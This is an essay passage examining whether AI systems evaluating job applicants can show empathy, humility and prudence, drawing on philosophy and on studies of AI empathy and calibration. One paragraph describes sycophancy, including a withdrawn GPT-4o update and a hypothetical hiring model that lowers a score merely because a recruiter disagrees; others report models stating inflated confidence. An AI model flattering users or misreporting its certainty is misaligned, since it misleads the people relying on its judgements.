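Bloom compares affective empathy to a spotlight because it picks out particular people, usually those who are nearby, familiar or similar to us, and neglects everyone else. It is also "innumerate", meaning it does not grow with the number of people affected. In Guernica's *The trouble with empathy*, Bloom says empathy makes us care more about a little girl stuck in a well than about climate change. He recommends reason and compassion instead, and describes compassion as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for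 others" (quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*).

The philosopher Jesse Prinz asks whether we would want empathetic juries and judges, and mostly answers no. His *Against Empathy* (2011) argues that moral judgement neither consists in empathy nor depends on it. We condemn a pickpocket even when the victim hasn't noticed the theft and so has no anger for us to share. When you help a stranger, I admire you without sharing the stranger's gratitude. Prinz is writing about moral approval, but the point applies at least as well to hiring. Ruth presumably feels hope and some dread about her application, but sharing those feelings would not help the recruiter judge whether she can plan maintenance.

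Prinz also cites an experiment, which Persson and Savulescu describe, in which people read about a woman waiting for medical treatment. They overwhelmingly chose to move her up the list, ahead of anonymous patients who needed treatment more. The same can easily happen in hiring. If the recruiter phones Ruth because her letter moved him, but doesn't phone a man with the same gap who writes stiffly, he gives her a chance that the man doesn't get. The choice also matters greatly to the patients who will depend on the hospital's ventilators, but the recruiter has no letters from them.

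The best-known evidence that evaluators favour people like themselves is Lauren Rivera's *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012). Rivera, a sociologist, interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite American law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed a hiring committee. Employers wanted competent candidates who also resembled them in leisure pursuits, experiences and self-presentation. They often gave these similarities more weight than who would be most productive.

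Empathy may not be the cause here, since being delighted to meet a fellow enthusiast is different from feeling someone's distress. These firms also had many capable applicants, which probably left more room for personal taste than there would be at the hospital. Rivera's study is good evidence that evaluators warm to people like themselves, but weaker evidence for Bloom's complaint about affective empathy.

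Bloom's alternatives to affective empathy may have the same fault. Persson and Savulescu point out that compassion and concern also favour people we know, and single identifiable people over anonymous crowds. Cognitive empathy is probably not immune either. A recruiter who has nursed a parent will think of caregiving as an explanation for an employment gap sooner than one who hasn't. If so, removing affective empathy would leave much of the bias in place, and the hospital would still need a way to correct it.

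### Regulated empathy

A defender of the virtue argument can reply that the virtue is empathy exercised well, not raw empathy, just as generosity does not mean giving money to whoever asks.

Persson and Savulescu explain how this could work. In their view, empathy is vividly imagining being another person and feeling what they feel, rather than actually feeling it. This puts it between the cognitive and affective kinds. Such imagining can be automatic, but we can also do it deliberately, so reason can direct it. The recruiter notices that Ruth's letter moved him and the stiff letter did not. He asks whether the difference is relevant, and concludes that prose style has little to do with maintenance planning. He then deliberately imagines the other applicant's situation, and phones both applicants. With a large group, he can imagine one arbitrary member and remind himself that the others are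 just as real. Persson and Savulescu accept that this only partly corrects the bias, since deliberate imagining usually produces weaker concern than spontaneous imagining.

But regulation now seems to account for the whole benefit. The recruiter worked out by reasoning that the style of the letters should not matter, so he could adopt the rule "phone everyone with an unexplained gap" and skip the imagining.

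Persson and Savulescu would answer that he also needs to be motivated. We can believe that someone is suffering and be entirely unmoved, and they argue that Bloom never explains what would make us care if empathy did not. This is a reasonable answer for a tired recruiter with sixty applications left to read. It is much less convincing for the hospital, which can make the phone call compulsory, or for software, which can follow a rule without caring about it.

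Regulation is not enough, though. Before the hospital had a rule about gaps, somebody had to suspect that a gap might hide something relevant. Discomfort at rejecting someone is sometimes the earliest sign that a rule has gone wrong, so affective empathy can be a useful warning. It is not very reliable, because we feel it when we read a moving letter but not for applicants who are unlike us. And a rule that makes the recruiter talk to Ruth by phone does not help him understand what she tells him.

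So the claim that a legitimate evaluator needs empathy is fairly plausible for cognitive empathy, at least in cases like Ruth's, and much less plausible for affective empathy. This is a problem for the argument against machines, because cognitive empathy is the kind they are most likely to have.

### Whether machines can have empathy

Montemayor and colleagues argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They confine the argument to clinical care, although they think it probably extends to other professions that rely on empathy. They also grant that AI may be quite good at cognitive empathy. Their claim is that it can't have the emotional kind, and they compare a machine with only cognitive empathy to a psychopath. The argument goes roughly as follows:

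- Empathy means imagining how this particular situation feels to this particular patient. The clinician's own emotional responses guide the imagining, which is different from applying a rule about how people generally feel.
- Following Wittgenstein, they hold that we don't work out what others feel by observing our own inner states and matching them to other people's expressions. An AI system could only proceed by inference of that sort.
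- Empathy is also a kind of attention, and a wish to help directs it. AI has no such wish, so if it picks out what matters to a patient, it does so by accident.

None of this depends on whether machines are conscious. Montemayor and colleagues say that a person can empathize without having any special qualitative experience, as long as she attends to the other person in the right way.

The point about inference doesn't fit language models very well. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text how people in various situations feel and what they say, and it doesn't need to consult inner states of its own. That may still not be empathy, but it isn't the procedure Montemayor and colleagues describe. I'm also not convinced that a machine could only get things right by accident. If the hospital tests a model on a thousand CVs, and the model asks about a gap whenever a good recruiter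 would, then its question to Ruth isn't an accident. Its training explains the question, whether or not it has any wish to help her.

In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, Montemayor (2023) allows that a general AI with real attention may eventually be possible, even without humanlike consciousness. If so, the part of the earlier argument that rests on attention may apply only to current machines, which also makes the obstacle look less like one of principle. The part about motives is harder to dismiss, since a machine could attend closely to Ruth without wanting anything for her.

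The psychologist Anat Perry concludes that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) explains her view that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, and making that effort shows the other person that she matters. On this view, better wording would not help an AI convey the same thing.

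*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) responds by asking whether AI's expressions of empathy do people any good, rather than whether AI can have empathy. In the paper's own informal tests, ChatGPT kept expressing empathy, did not withhold it from strangers and did not favour particular groups. It also cited norms of fairness when declining to put someone it had expressed empathy for ahead of others. Bloom is one of the paper's four authors, and its argument is largely consistent with his criticism of empathy. Most of that criticism is about what the feeling makes people do, and a machine that produces kind words without the feeling might avoid those effects.

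This is a good reply if the purpose is to comfort someone, but it doesn't show that Montemayor and colleagues are wrong about what machines lack. It also doesn't quite address evaluation, because making Ruth feel better doesn't make a verdict legitimate. Inzlicht and colleagues also worry that unconditional empathy could validate harmful behaviour, such as a wish to exploit a partner. They say empathy needs "moral discernment", and leave open whether AI has enough of it. An evaluator seems to need it even more than a comforter does.

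The objection that machines cannot feel also sets an unusually high standard. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI systems can plausibly do. Applying that definition to recruiters but requiring machines to feel would repeat the shift in meaning that threatens the whole virtue argument. This does not settle whether a machine that merely imitates concern could count as having the virtue.

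### Experiments on AI-written empathy

People often rate AI's expressions of empathy above those of humans, including trained ones. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four preregistered experiments with 556 participants in total. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from people and GPT-4. Participants read the replies in pairs, rated how compassionate each was on a five-point scale, and picked the better one.

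In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online volunteers. In the other two, they came from crisis-line workers in Toronto. The third experiment, with 247 participants, is the most informative because it used the crisis workers and varied whether participants knew who wrote each reply. The AI replies scored 4.08 on average and the crisis workers' replies 3.47. Labeling the replies by source cut the AI's advantage by about half, from 0.83 points to 0.38.

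The label "expert" calls for some caution. These workers train to help people over the telephone, but here they were writing to fictional strangers. Readers rated their replies no higher than those of the selected volunteers, and those readers were bystanders rather than the people in need of comfort.

Other researchers isolated the effect of the label by keeping the words the same. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin, Perry and colleagues, reports nine studies with over 6,000 participants. People found the same AI-generated message more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent it. Wenger and colleagues add that participants also gave supposedly human messages lower ratings if they suspected that AI had edited them. The lower ratings were mainly for affective empathy and concern, and some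 participants preferred to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI one immediately.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether the stated author of relationship advice affects how people rate it. It used 50 pieces of advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, chosen because earlier readers had found them the most humanlike. The study told participants that the author was a human or an AI, regardless of the truth. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label made no significant difference to any rating. But nearly a third of the original sample could not remember which label they had seen, so participants may not have noticed it.

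In the second experiment, with 500 participants, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page. This time the AI label lowered ratings of affective empathy from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5, and also lowered ratings of overall quality. Its effects on cognitive empathy and concern did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance, though concern missed it only narrowly. Whatever the label, participants rated the AI's advice about two thirds of a point higher for cognitive empathy. Readers seem more willing to believe that a machine has understood someone than that it has felt anything.

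In four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants chose a human over an AI as their source of empathy between 57% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies higher. In the most realistic study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose who should respond to each. Most came back to read real replies to one or two of them. They again rated the AI replies as more empathetic, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. This comparison is imperfect because people rated the AI on situations for which they had chosen it.

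The same studies offer mixed evidence on Perry's idea about effort. People felt more cared for when they thought the responder had tried hard, but they thought the AI had tried harder than the humans, perhaps because its replies looked more thorough.

### Being comforted and being judged

None of the responders in these experiments had any power over the people they were responding to, which could make a large difference. Inzlicht and colleagues cite evidence that people often tell a virtual agent more than they would tell a person, because they are less worried that it will judge them. But Ruth knows that the hospital's model is judging her when it asks about her two blank years. She might well tell a kind recruiter more, or she might prefer typing her answer to a machine to explaining her father's illness to a stranger on the phone. We can't learn which from studies of comfort.

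A comforter can also be generous to everyone, but the hospital has one job and must reject all but one of its four hundred applicants. A model that found something to validate in every application would be pleasant to deal with but useless as an evaluator. Warmth may even do harm if it makes a careless rejection harder to recognise.

How much felt empathy matters probably depends on the role. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts an AI care assistant, which mainly has to help, with settings such as mental health therapy, where many think that the patient must feel truly cared for. In this respect an evaluator seems closer to the care assistant. Ruth can get a fair hearing from someone who feels nothing for her, but not from someone who misunderstands what she did with the boilers. (Mercy may be different, since it asks for more than a fair hearing.)

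The experiments do not measure that kind of understanding. Festor and colleagues asked whether the author "seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee", which is a question about impressions. Seeming to understand may be most of what a comforter needs, but an evaluator's understanding has to be correct. A more relevant test would ask recruiters and models what the gaps in real applicants' CVs probably meant and what they would ask about them, then compare the answers with the applicants' own accounts. It should include plenty of applicants whose lives are unlike the recruiters', because Bloom and Prinz would expect people to do worst on those cases. Models could do badly on them too, if their training text contains little about lives like Ruth's.

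## Humility in the evaluator

Even a perceptive recruiter will misread some applicants. He may not know what a marine certificate covers, or may decide after two minutes on the phone that Ruth is being evasive. Humility affects what he does about the chance that he is wrong.

### Owning one's limitations

*Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) defines the trait as "proper attentiveness to, and owning of, one's intellectual limitations". Limitations include gaps in knowledge, bad memory, missing skills and a habit of jumping to conclusions. Being attentive to a limitation means it comes to mind when it matters. Owning it means believing you have it and that it causes some of your mistakes, admitting it, caring about it, and feeling regret rather than hostility when it shows. A recruiter who owns his ignorance of ship engines will tell the hiring manager that he can't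 judge Ruth's certificate, and ask an engineer. One who is merely aware of his ignorance might score the certificate as zero without asking anyone.

The philosophers Robert Roberts and Jay Wood offer a rival account, in which humility is mainly an unusually low concern for one's own status and entitlements. Whitcomb and colleagues give the counterexample of Professor P, who loves ideas so much that he never thinks about his rank, but who covers up his mistakes whenever someone finds one. A recruiter could likewise be free of vanity and still unwilling to reconsider a rejection.

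Church and Barrett's *Intellectual Humility* criticises both accounts and defines humility, roughly, as accurately tracking how well supported one's beliefs are. This definition comes closest to something we could measure in a machine. But Whitcomb and colleagues give a counterexample to a similar view, in which a man correctly believes that his opinions on current affairs are unjustified but keeps making pronouncements anyway. If the recruiter is privately 55% sure that Ruth is unsuitable but writes "clearly unsuitable" in her file, the accuracy of his private belief doesn't help her. Other people act on an evaluator's verdicts, so an account of his humility should cover what he does with his doubts.

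### Low confidence, indecision and modesty

A humble evaluator can be highly confident. An engineer with twenty years at sea may be justified in being 95% sure that Ruth's certificate covers the work. Whitcomb and colleagues describe the opposite fault to arrogance as "servility", the tendency to exaggerate or dwell on one's limitations. A servile recruiter drops a sound judgement as soon as a senior colleague frowns at it.

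Humility is also different from indecision. A humble evaluator decides once more reading won't tell him anything new. If the recruiter leaves Ruth on the "maybe" pile until someone else has the job, he has rejected her without taking responsibility for it.

Philosophers disagree about whether modesty differs from humility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018). Most of the work on modesty concerns how people relate to their own merits. A recruiter who never boasts about his eye for talent may still trust it completely. The entry also notes that no purely behavioural account of modesty can be right, because it could not distinguish modesty from false modesty. Likewise, a machine's expressions of doubt do not by themselves show that it is humble.

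### Humility towards the applicant

An evaluator can also show humility by treating his verdict as open to revision and as much less than a verdict on the person's worth. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry root humility in the recognition that everyone has equal moral worth, whatever their good qualities. On that view, judging Ruth "not suitable for this post" does not change her moral worth.

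*Humble AI* (Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues, 2023) argues that people naturally take a prediction about their behaviour as an assessment of their character, even if the system only estimated a risk.

Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, argues that owning one's limitations, properly described, already involves other people, although some of the interpersonal qualities associated with humility belong to other virtues. In evaluators, respect for the applicant does seem to come partly from owning one's limitations. A CV and a phone call show very little of someone's life, and a recruiter who keeps that in mind has no basis for a verdict on Ruth's worth. He also has a reason to reopen her file if she writes back about the boilers.

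### Calibration, abstention and deferral

A machine can be calibrated, abstain and defer, and these abilities correspond roughly to parts of humility. An evaluator is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. It abstains when it gives no verdict, and defers when it passes the case to someone else.

Suppose an evaluator marks 200 applicants as suitable or unsuitable, is 90% confident each time, and is right about 140 of them. It is right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 20 points. (This assumes that someone eventually learns all 200 right answers, which in hiring nobody does.)

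The evaluator could close the gap by stating 70% for everyone. It would then be calibrated, but its confidence would not show which applications to check. It does better if it can tell the hard cases from the easy ones. Suppose it judges 90 of 100 straightforward applicants correctly, but only 50 of the other 100, who include Ruth. Stating 90% for the first group and 50% for the second would be both calibrated and informative.

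The Brier score captures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability that a verdict is right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

| Stated confidence | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for everyone | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 70% for everyone | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
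| 90% for clear cases, 50% for doubtful ones | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.17 |

Every row has the same verdicts and the same 60 mistakes. To reduce the mistakes, someone has to act on the doubt. If the evaluator sends the 100 doubtful cases to a second reader who gets 75 of them right, the total rises from 140 to 165 and the mistakes fall to 35. If the second reader gets only 50 right, the hospital has paid for extra reading and gained nothing, and if he gets 40 right, the mistakes rise to 70. These are the hard cases, so a reader's usual record probably overstates how well he will do on them. The recruiter with sixty applications still to read may do no better than chance.

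If the hospital interviews only applicants marked suitable, it in effect rejects everyone the evaluator abstains on, unless a second reader judges them. The evaluator's 90% accuracy does not reflect these rejections, because it covers only the applicants it still judges.

### How well calibrated language models are

A language model will give a number for its confidence if asked, but it generates that number the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that favours a different type of model, argues that a language model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right".

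A model's stated confidence is informative, though often too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

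To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at death and estimate the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the one-year range, the models' confidence averaged 34%, while the true probability was about 10%. But over the whole test, the models built for step-by-step reasoning averaged 53.5% confidence and a score of 54.2%, while the others averaged 66.5% confidence and a score of 52.8%. Generating text therefore does not inevitably lead to overconfidence.

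Newer models vary a lot in how well calibrated they are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The two best models had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), against 0.105 for a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. One of the two, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst by far was one of Google's more recent releases, so an employer can't assume that a new model is well calibrated.

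The confidence that weaker models state can be close to useless. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that some models answered only 16% to 29% of the questions on a hard test correctly, but stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside the models it examined, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the models' internal activity to align the two made the stated confidence much more accurate.

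Models also have to decline to answer when they should. In a 2025 benchmark cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, extra reasoning training could make models worse at abstaining from questions that have no answer.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, is easy to mistake for humility. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Suppose the hospital's model scores Ruth at 70, the recruiter types "Really? She looks weak to me", and the score drops to 50. The recruiter has given no new information about Ruth, so the change resembles servility. The hospital can test for this by submitting the same applications with and without a recruiter's opinion.

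Unlike a quiz question, "Is Ruth suitable?" has no answer key. A model that is well calibrated on quiz questions about kiosks and ages at death may be badly calibrated when it evaluates maintenance planners.

### Confidence in interviews

Human evaluators also have trouble judging how much they know. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked 76 students to interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grades for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers saw the student's previous grade average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor available.

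In one condition, the interviewee secretly switched to meaningless answers halfway through. The interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and the interviewee chose an answer based on the first letters of the question's last two words. The interviews carried on much as normal. Interviewers who received these answers were as likely as the others to report that they had learned something valuable.

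The interviews also made predictions worse. Predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.31 after an interview and 0.61 without one, while the previous grade average alone correlated at 0.65. Dana and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which irrelevant detail draws attention away from good evidence. In a second experiment, 64 students who watched recorded interviews predicted about as well with them as without them. In a third, 57% of 169 students ranked an interview with random answers above no interview. The evidence that interviews create misplaced confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make predictions worse. The participants were also students predicting grades, and the previous average gave them an unusually good predictor.

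Given this result, if the recruiter uses the phone call to chat with Ruth for twenty minutes and get a feel for her, he may only become surer of whatever he already thought, but he learns a fact he lacked if he asks what she did during the two blank years.

Some experienced evaluators do doubt themselves. Michael Inzlicht, the psychologist who has defended empathic AI, wrote *I Just Evaluated 200 Applications and I Have No Idea* (2026) just after ranking 30 students for an award and sorting 200 job applications without AI. Inzlicht admits to having "little confidence in the quality of my comparative judgments" and, after decades of this work, thinks that a candidate's place in the pile or the evaluator's headache skews the result. Inzlicht has started to wonder whether avoiding AI was the responsible choice.

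This is one person's account, but it shows how someone can admit a limitation without acting on it. The evaluator judged the 200 applicants on gut feelings, and doubting those feelings afterwards did not change that. The applicants would benefit if the doubt led to a change, such as having a second person read the files in a different order.

### The mistakes nobody sees

An evaluator has to find out when it was wrong to become better calibrated. Employers can find this out only for the people they hire. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that it also affects loans, health care and criminal justice.

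Suppose the evaluator marks 40 of the 200 applicants as suitable, the employer hires them all, and 30 do well. Of the 160 it rejects, 50 would have done well too. The evaluator has made 60 mistakes, but the employer sees only the 10 bad hires and a respectable success rate of 75%. If the evaluator becomes stricter, the visible mistakes will probably fall while the hidden ones rise.

Neither people nor machines can learn from mistakes that stay hidden. If the hospital has never employed anyone with a marine certificate, nothing in its records could show that rejecting Ruth was an error. Comparing a model's scores with how the people hired later did in the job is still worth doing, but it leaves out everyone the hospital turned away.

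Occasionally we find out by chance how rejected applicants would have done. Dana and colleagues describe how in 1979 the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more students, whom it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of their training and one further year, these students didn't differ meaningfully from those the school had first accepted in dropout rates, academic and clinical performance, or honours. One case doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but here the interviews hadn't helped the school choose better students.

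An employer can also look for hidden mistakes. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) used records from a large American company to compare two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty and learned from the results. For example, if it put Ruth's chance at 30%, give or take 15 points, and a more conventional applicant's at 35%, give or take 3, it would score Ruth 45 and the other applicant 38, so it would interview Ruth.

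The company's recruiters gave 9.4% of interviews to Black or Hispanic applicants. The first algorithm would have given these applicants 4.2%, and the exploring one 24.3%. Li and colleagues estimate that 10% of the people the recruiters chose to interview were hired, compared with 32% for the first algorithm and 27% for the exploring one.

These are estimates, because many of the applicants the algorithms selected were never interviewed. "Hired" means only that an applicant received and accepted an offer, not that they did the job well, although for the few workers with performance ratings, higher scores from the algorithms did seem to go with better ratings. Even so, the exploring algorithm does something close to what a humble evaluator should do, because it counts uncertainty about an applicant as a reason to find out more.

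### Humble AI and its trial

Knowles and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI that makes predictions about people, under the headings of scepticism, curiosity and commitment. Developers should assume that the model is missing relevant information, give some people below the cutoff a chance and see what happens, and accept some loss of efficiency to avoid wrongly distrusting people, for instance by having the system flag uncertain cases and pass them to a person. The humility here belongs to the people who build and use the system. Knowles and colleagues don't attribute attitudes to AI, but they point out that a developer can adjust a model's cutoff directly, which nobody can do with a recruiter's distrust.

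In *Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025), researchers from IBM, Lancaster University and the recruitment software company Workable tried this on a widely used hiring platform. They repeatedly hid random parts of each candidate's profile and had the existing model score what remained. They then drew from these scores to simulate many rankings, which gave each candidate a probability for each possible rank.

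In the prototype, recruiters could switch from the ordinary ranked list to one ordered by average rank. A separate list showed the candidates whose possible ranks varied most, and recruiters could choose how many of these candidates to see.

With 1,000 candidates per job and 50 places on the shortlist, most candidates were hard to tell apart. The ordinary and "humble" shortlists often had little in common. Based on the reported overlaps, they shared about 41 of 50 names for a pharmaceutical warehouse job, one for a sales executive and none for a business development manager.

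Nair and colleagues take this as grounds for caution about such rankings, but it may partly reflect their method. A profile with random parts missing is not the profile that the candidate submitted, so the spread of scores shows how sensitive the model is to missing information. They could not check whether it also shows how likely the model is to be wrong, because nobody knows the true outcome of a screening decision. In their simulation, which used an invented true ranking and artificial noise, average ranks came closer to the truth than single scores did, roughly as one would expect from averaging out noise.

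The trial also did not show whether recruiters would make better decisions with the new display. The only feedback came from a half-day workshop with 30 recruiters, HR staff and policy makers. They liked the general idea, but one of them pointed out that recruiters might attribute the uncertainty to the candidate. If Ruth appears on a list headed "uncertain", a busy recruiter could easily conclude that she is a doubtful applicant, even though the doubt is about the model. Participants also said recruiters are short of time, so having a second list to read is a real drawback.

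### Outputs and motives

A defender of the virtue argument can object that all of this concerns outputs, whereas humility depends on the evaluator's motives. A calibrated model states its limits, and may defer because of them, but it doesn't care about them or regret them. Whitcomb and colleagues add that owning one's limitations is an intellectual virtue only if it comes from a desire for things like truth and understanding. They imagine a greedy manager who cultivates the habits of a humble person because his company promotes humble people. He has the trait but not the virtue, and a model that cares about nothing seems even further from having it.

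For Ruth, the habits seem to be what counts. If the greedy manager sends her certificate to an engineer because he wants a promotion, she gets the same hearing a lover of truth would have given her. A recruiter's sincere regret about his limits doesn't help her if he carries on rejecting people on a hunch.

The motive matters more where nobody is checking. The manager's good habits last as long as his staff rate him on them. Wrongful rejections don't affect his ratings, so he has no reason to look for them, while someone who really wanted to know how well he judged people would have one. A model has a similar weakness. A model tuned on the records of people an employer hired may become well calibrated about people like them but stay badly wrong about people like Ruth.

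This is a better argument for humility than the complaint that machines don't care, but it supports only part of the conclusion. A recruiter can't learn about his wrongful rejections, however much he wants to, unless the hospital gives some doubtful applicants a chance. Once a rule requires this, for example by reserving two interview places in every round for the applicants the hospital is least sure about, the evaluator's motive matters much less, as it did once the phone call was compulsory.

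## Prudence in the evaluator

A rule that reserves interview places for uncertain applicants might get Ruth an interview. But the advertisement asks for work in the past year, and in that time she has only looked after the boilers and the lift in her father's building, unpaid. Someone still has to decide whether that counts and, if it doesn't, whether to waive the requirement. Prudence, or practical wisdom, is the ability to make decisions like this well.

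### Aristotle and Aquinas on prudence

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about what is good for human beings and to act on the result. It requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, is less able to improve people's health than someone who knows only that chicken is good for them. Likewise, a recruiter can know why hospitals ask for recent work and still fail to see that keeping old boilers running counts as recent work.

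Knowledge of this kind comes from experience, which takes time. Aristotle observes that young people can be excellent mathematicians, but that in subjects whose principles come from experience they "merely use the proper language". One could suspect that a language model also uses the proper language without having the knowledge.

Prudence matters most where a general rule goes wrong. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the same work, Aristotle explains that a legislator must write for most cases, knowing that the law will fail in some. The fault lies in the subject matter, because human affairs vary too much for any general wording to cover. Equity means correcting the law in those cases by deciding as the legislator would have if he had thought of them. Aristotle compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit each stone. Whoever wrote "within the past year" was presumably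 worried about skills going out of date, and would probably have accepted the boilers.

Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian who built on Aristotle's account, gives a starker example in *Epieikeia* (the Greek word for equity). The law tells you to return whatever someone has left with you for safekeeping. But if a madman left his sword and demands it back in a rage, you should keep it. You should not follow the law in this case, but that does not make it a bad law. Aquinas lets anyone depart from the letter of the law where following it would obviously do harm, but he leaves the interpretation of doubtful cases to the ruler. At the hospital, the recruiter would similarly take doubtful cases to whoever wrote the advertisement.

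An exception to a rule can go against the person it concerns, as when the madman is refused his sword. Suppose another applicant has the diploma and worked for one week last March, but did nothing technical for five years before that. He meets the requirement as written, but a prudent evaluator would still doubt that his skills are up to date.

### Caution, cleverness and skill

In everyday English, "prudent" mainly means careful. For Aquinas, caution is only one of eight parts of prudence, and Catholic Treasury Network's list of them also includes memory, foresight and shrewdness. A hospital recruiter who rejects every unusual candidate because nobody blames him for rejections is cautious, but he isn't prudent if the hospital loses its best candidate that way.

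Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at reaching any given goal. In New Advent's *Prudence, considered in itself*, Aquinas mentions the "prudent robber", who is good at planning robberies. A model tuned to predict who will stay in a job for a year is clever in this sense. Aristotle called cleverness laudable when the goal is noble, but cleverness alone would never lead anyone to notice that staying for a year was the wrong goal.

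A deliberate mistake shows a lack of prudence but not a lack of technical skill. A potter who spoils a pot on purpose is a better potter than one who spoils it by accident, but a recruiter who knowingly misjudges an applicant is less prudent than one who makes an honest mistake.

Aristotle thought nobody could be practically wise without being good, which sounds like a very high standard for an evaluator. Aquinas makes the standard easier to meet by allowing for a prudence that is real but incomplete, because it serves a particular business rather than life as a whole. We can call someone a prudent sailor, for example, without implying that he is a good man. Choosing a maintenance planner seems to need this kind of prudence.

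Aquinas also divides the work of prudence into taking counsel, judging and commanding, and treats commanding as its main act. An evaluator who says that Ruth is suitable has judged but not commanded. He needs something closer to the two lesser virtues that Aquinas describes in *Of The Virtues Which Are Connected With Prudence*. *Synesis* is good judgement where the common rules apply, and *gnome* is good judgement where they do not and one has to go back to higher principles. Judging and commanding are no longer separate if the hospital lets a score reject people automatically.

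### What prudence does in an evaluation

For someone evaluating applicants, prudence has at least four uses:

- Seeing which features matter. Ruth's application contains a certificate, a gap, a spelling mistake and an address in another town, and nothing on the page marks the certificate as the important one. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, treats this ability in judges as a kind of perception. We perceive other people as people all the time without effort, but we also get it badly wrong, as when observers took the gestures of autistic people to be meaningless. Van Grunsven adds that anyone with a fixed picture of another person is already misperceiving them.
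- Weighing goods that have no common scale. Ruth may be the best at diagnosing faults while someone else is the best at scheduling. Fairness also counts against waiving the requirement for her, since other people presumably read "within the past year" and did not apply.
- Making exceptions, in both directions.
- Questioning the criteria. If a third good ship's engineer in a row fails for lack of a diploma, the advertisement is probably wrong. Aquinas's distinction between judging a case and judging the law applies here, because a recruiter may have the authority to do one and not the other.

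A checklist helps with the first of these only if its author anticipated the relevant feature. Prudence is therefore harder to replace with a procedure than the feeling of concern that prompted the phone call to Ruth.

### The argument that machines cannot have it

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that no AI system can have practical wisdom. They were writing in 2023, but they mean the conclusion to hold in principle. In outline:

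1. Practical circumstances are particular and always changing, so someone who acts well consistently must know when to break a rule and what to do instead.
2. No rule or set of if-then instructions gives the wise action in every possible situation. ("Do what a wise person would do" is a correct rule, but a program can't use it.)
3. A machine can act only on rules that people have coded, on heuristics that they have trained it to follow, or on a probability distribution over its training examples.
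4. Therefore a machine cannot have practical wisdom.

Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could reach the moral level of a nice teenager, who means well and behaves well in routine situations. In one of their examples, a person has promised to water a colleague's geraniums but then gets the chance to hear a favourite band in another city. Some adults would forgive a broken promise here, but the teenager insists that a promise is a promise. Groff and Symons expect a machine to be similarly inflexible. This prediction now looks wrong, since a current chatbot would be more likely to suggest asking a neighbour to water the plants.

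Their point about ranking values is harder to answer. Suppose a system learns respect for persons from one set of examples and fairness from another. When the two conflict, something has to determine which takes priority. A third set of examples could do that, but then the system might need a fourth to determine when to rely on the third.

But people face the same regress. If the recruiter needed a principle to decide when fairness outweighs kindness, he would need another to decide when to apply the first. Aristotle stops the regress by saying that the wise person perceives what the particular case calls for. A machine can also learn the trade-off directly, without separate training for each value, if its designers show it cases in which respect and fairness conflict, together with good verdicts on them.

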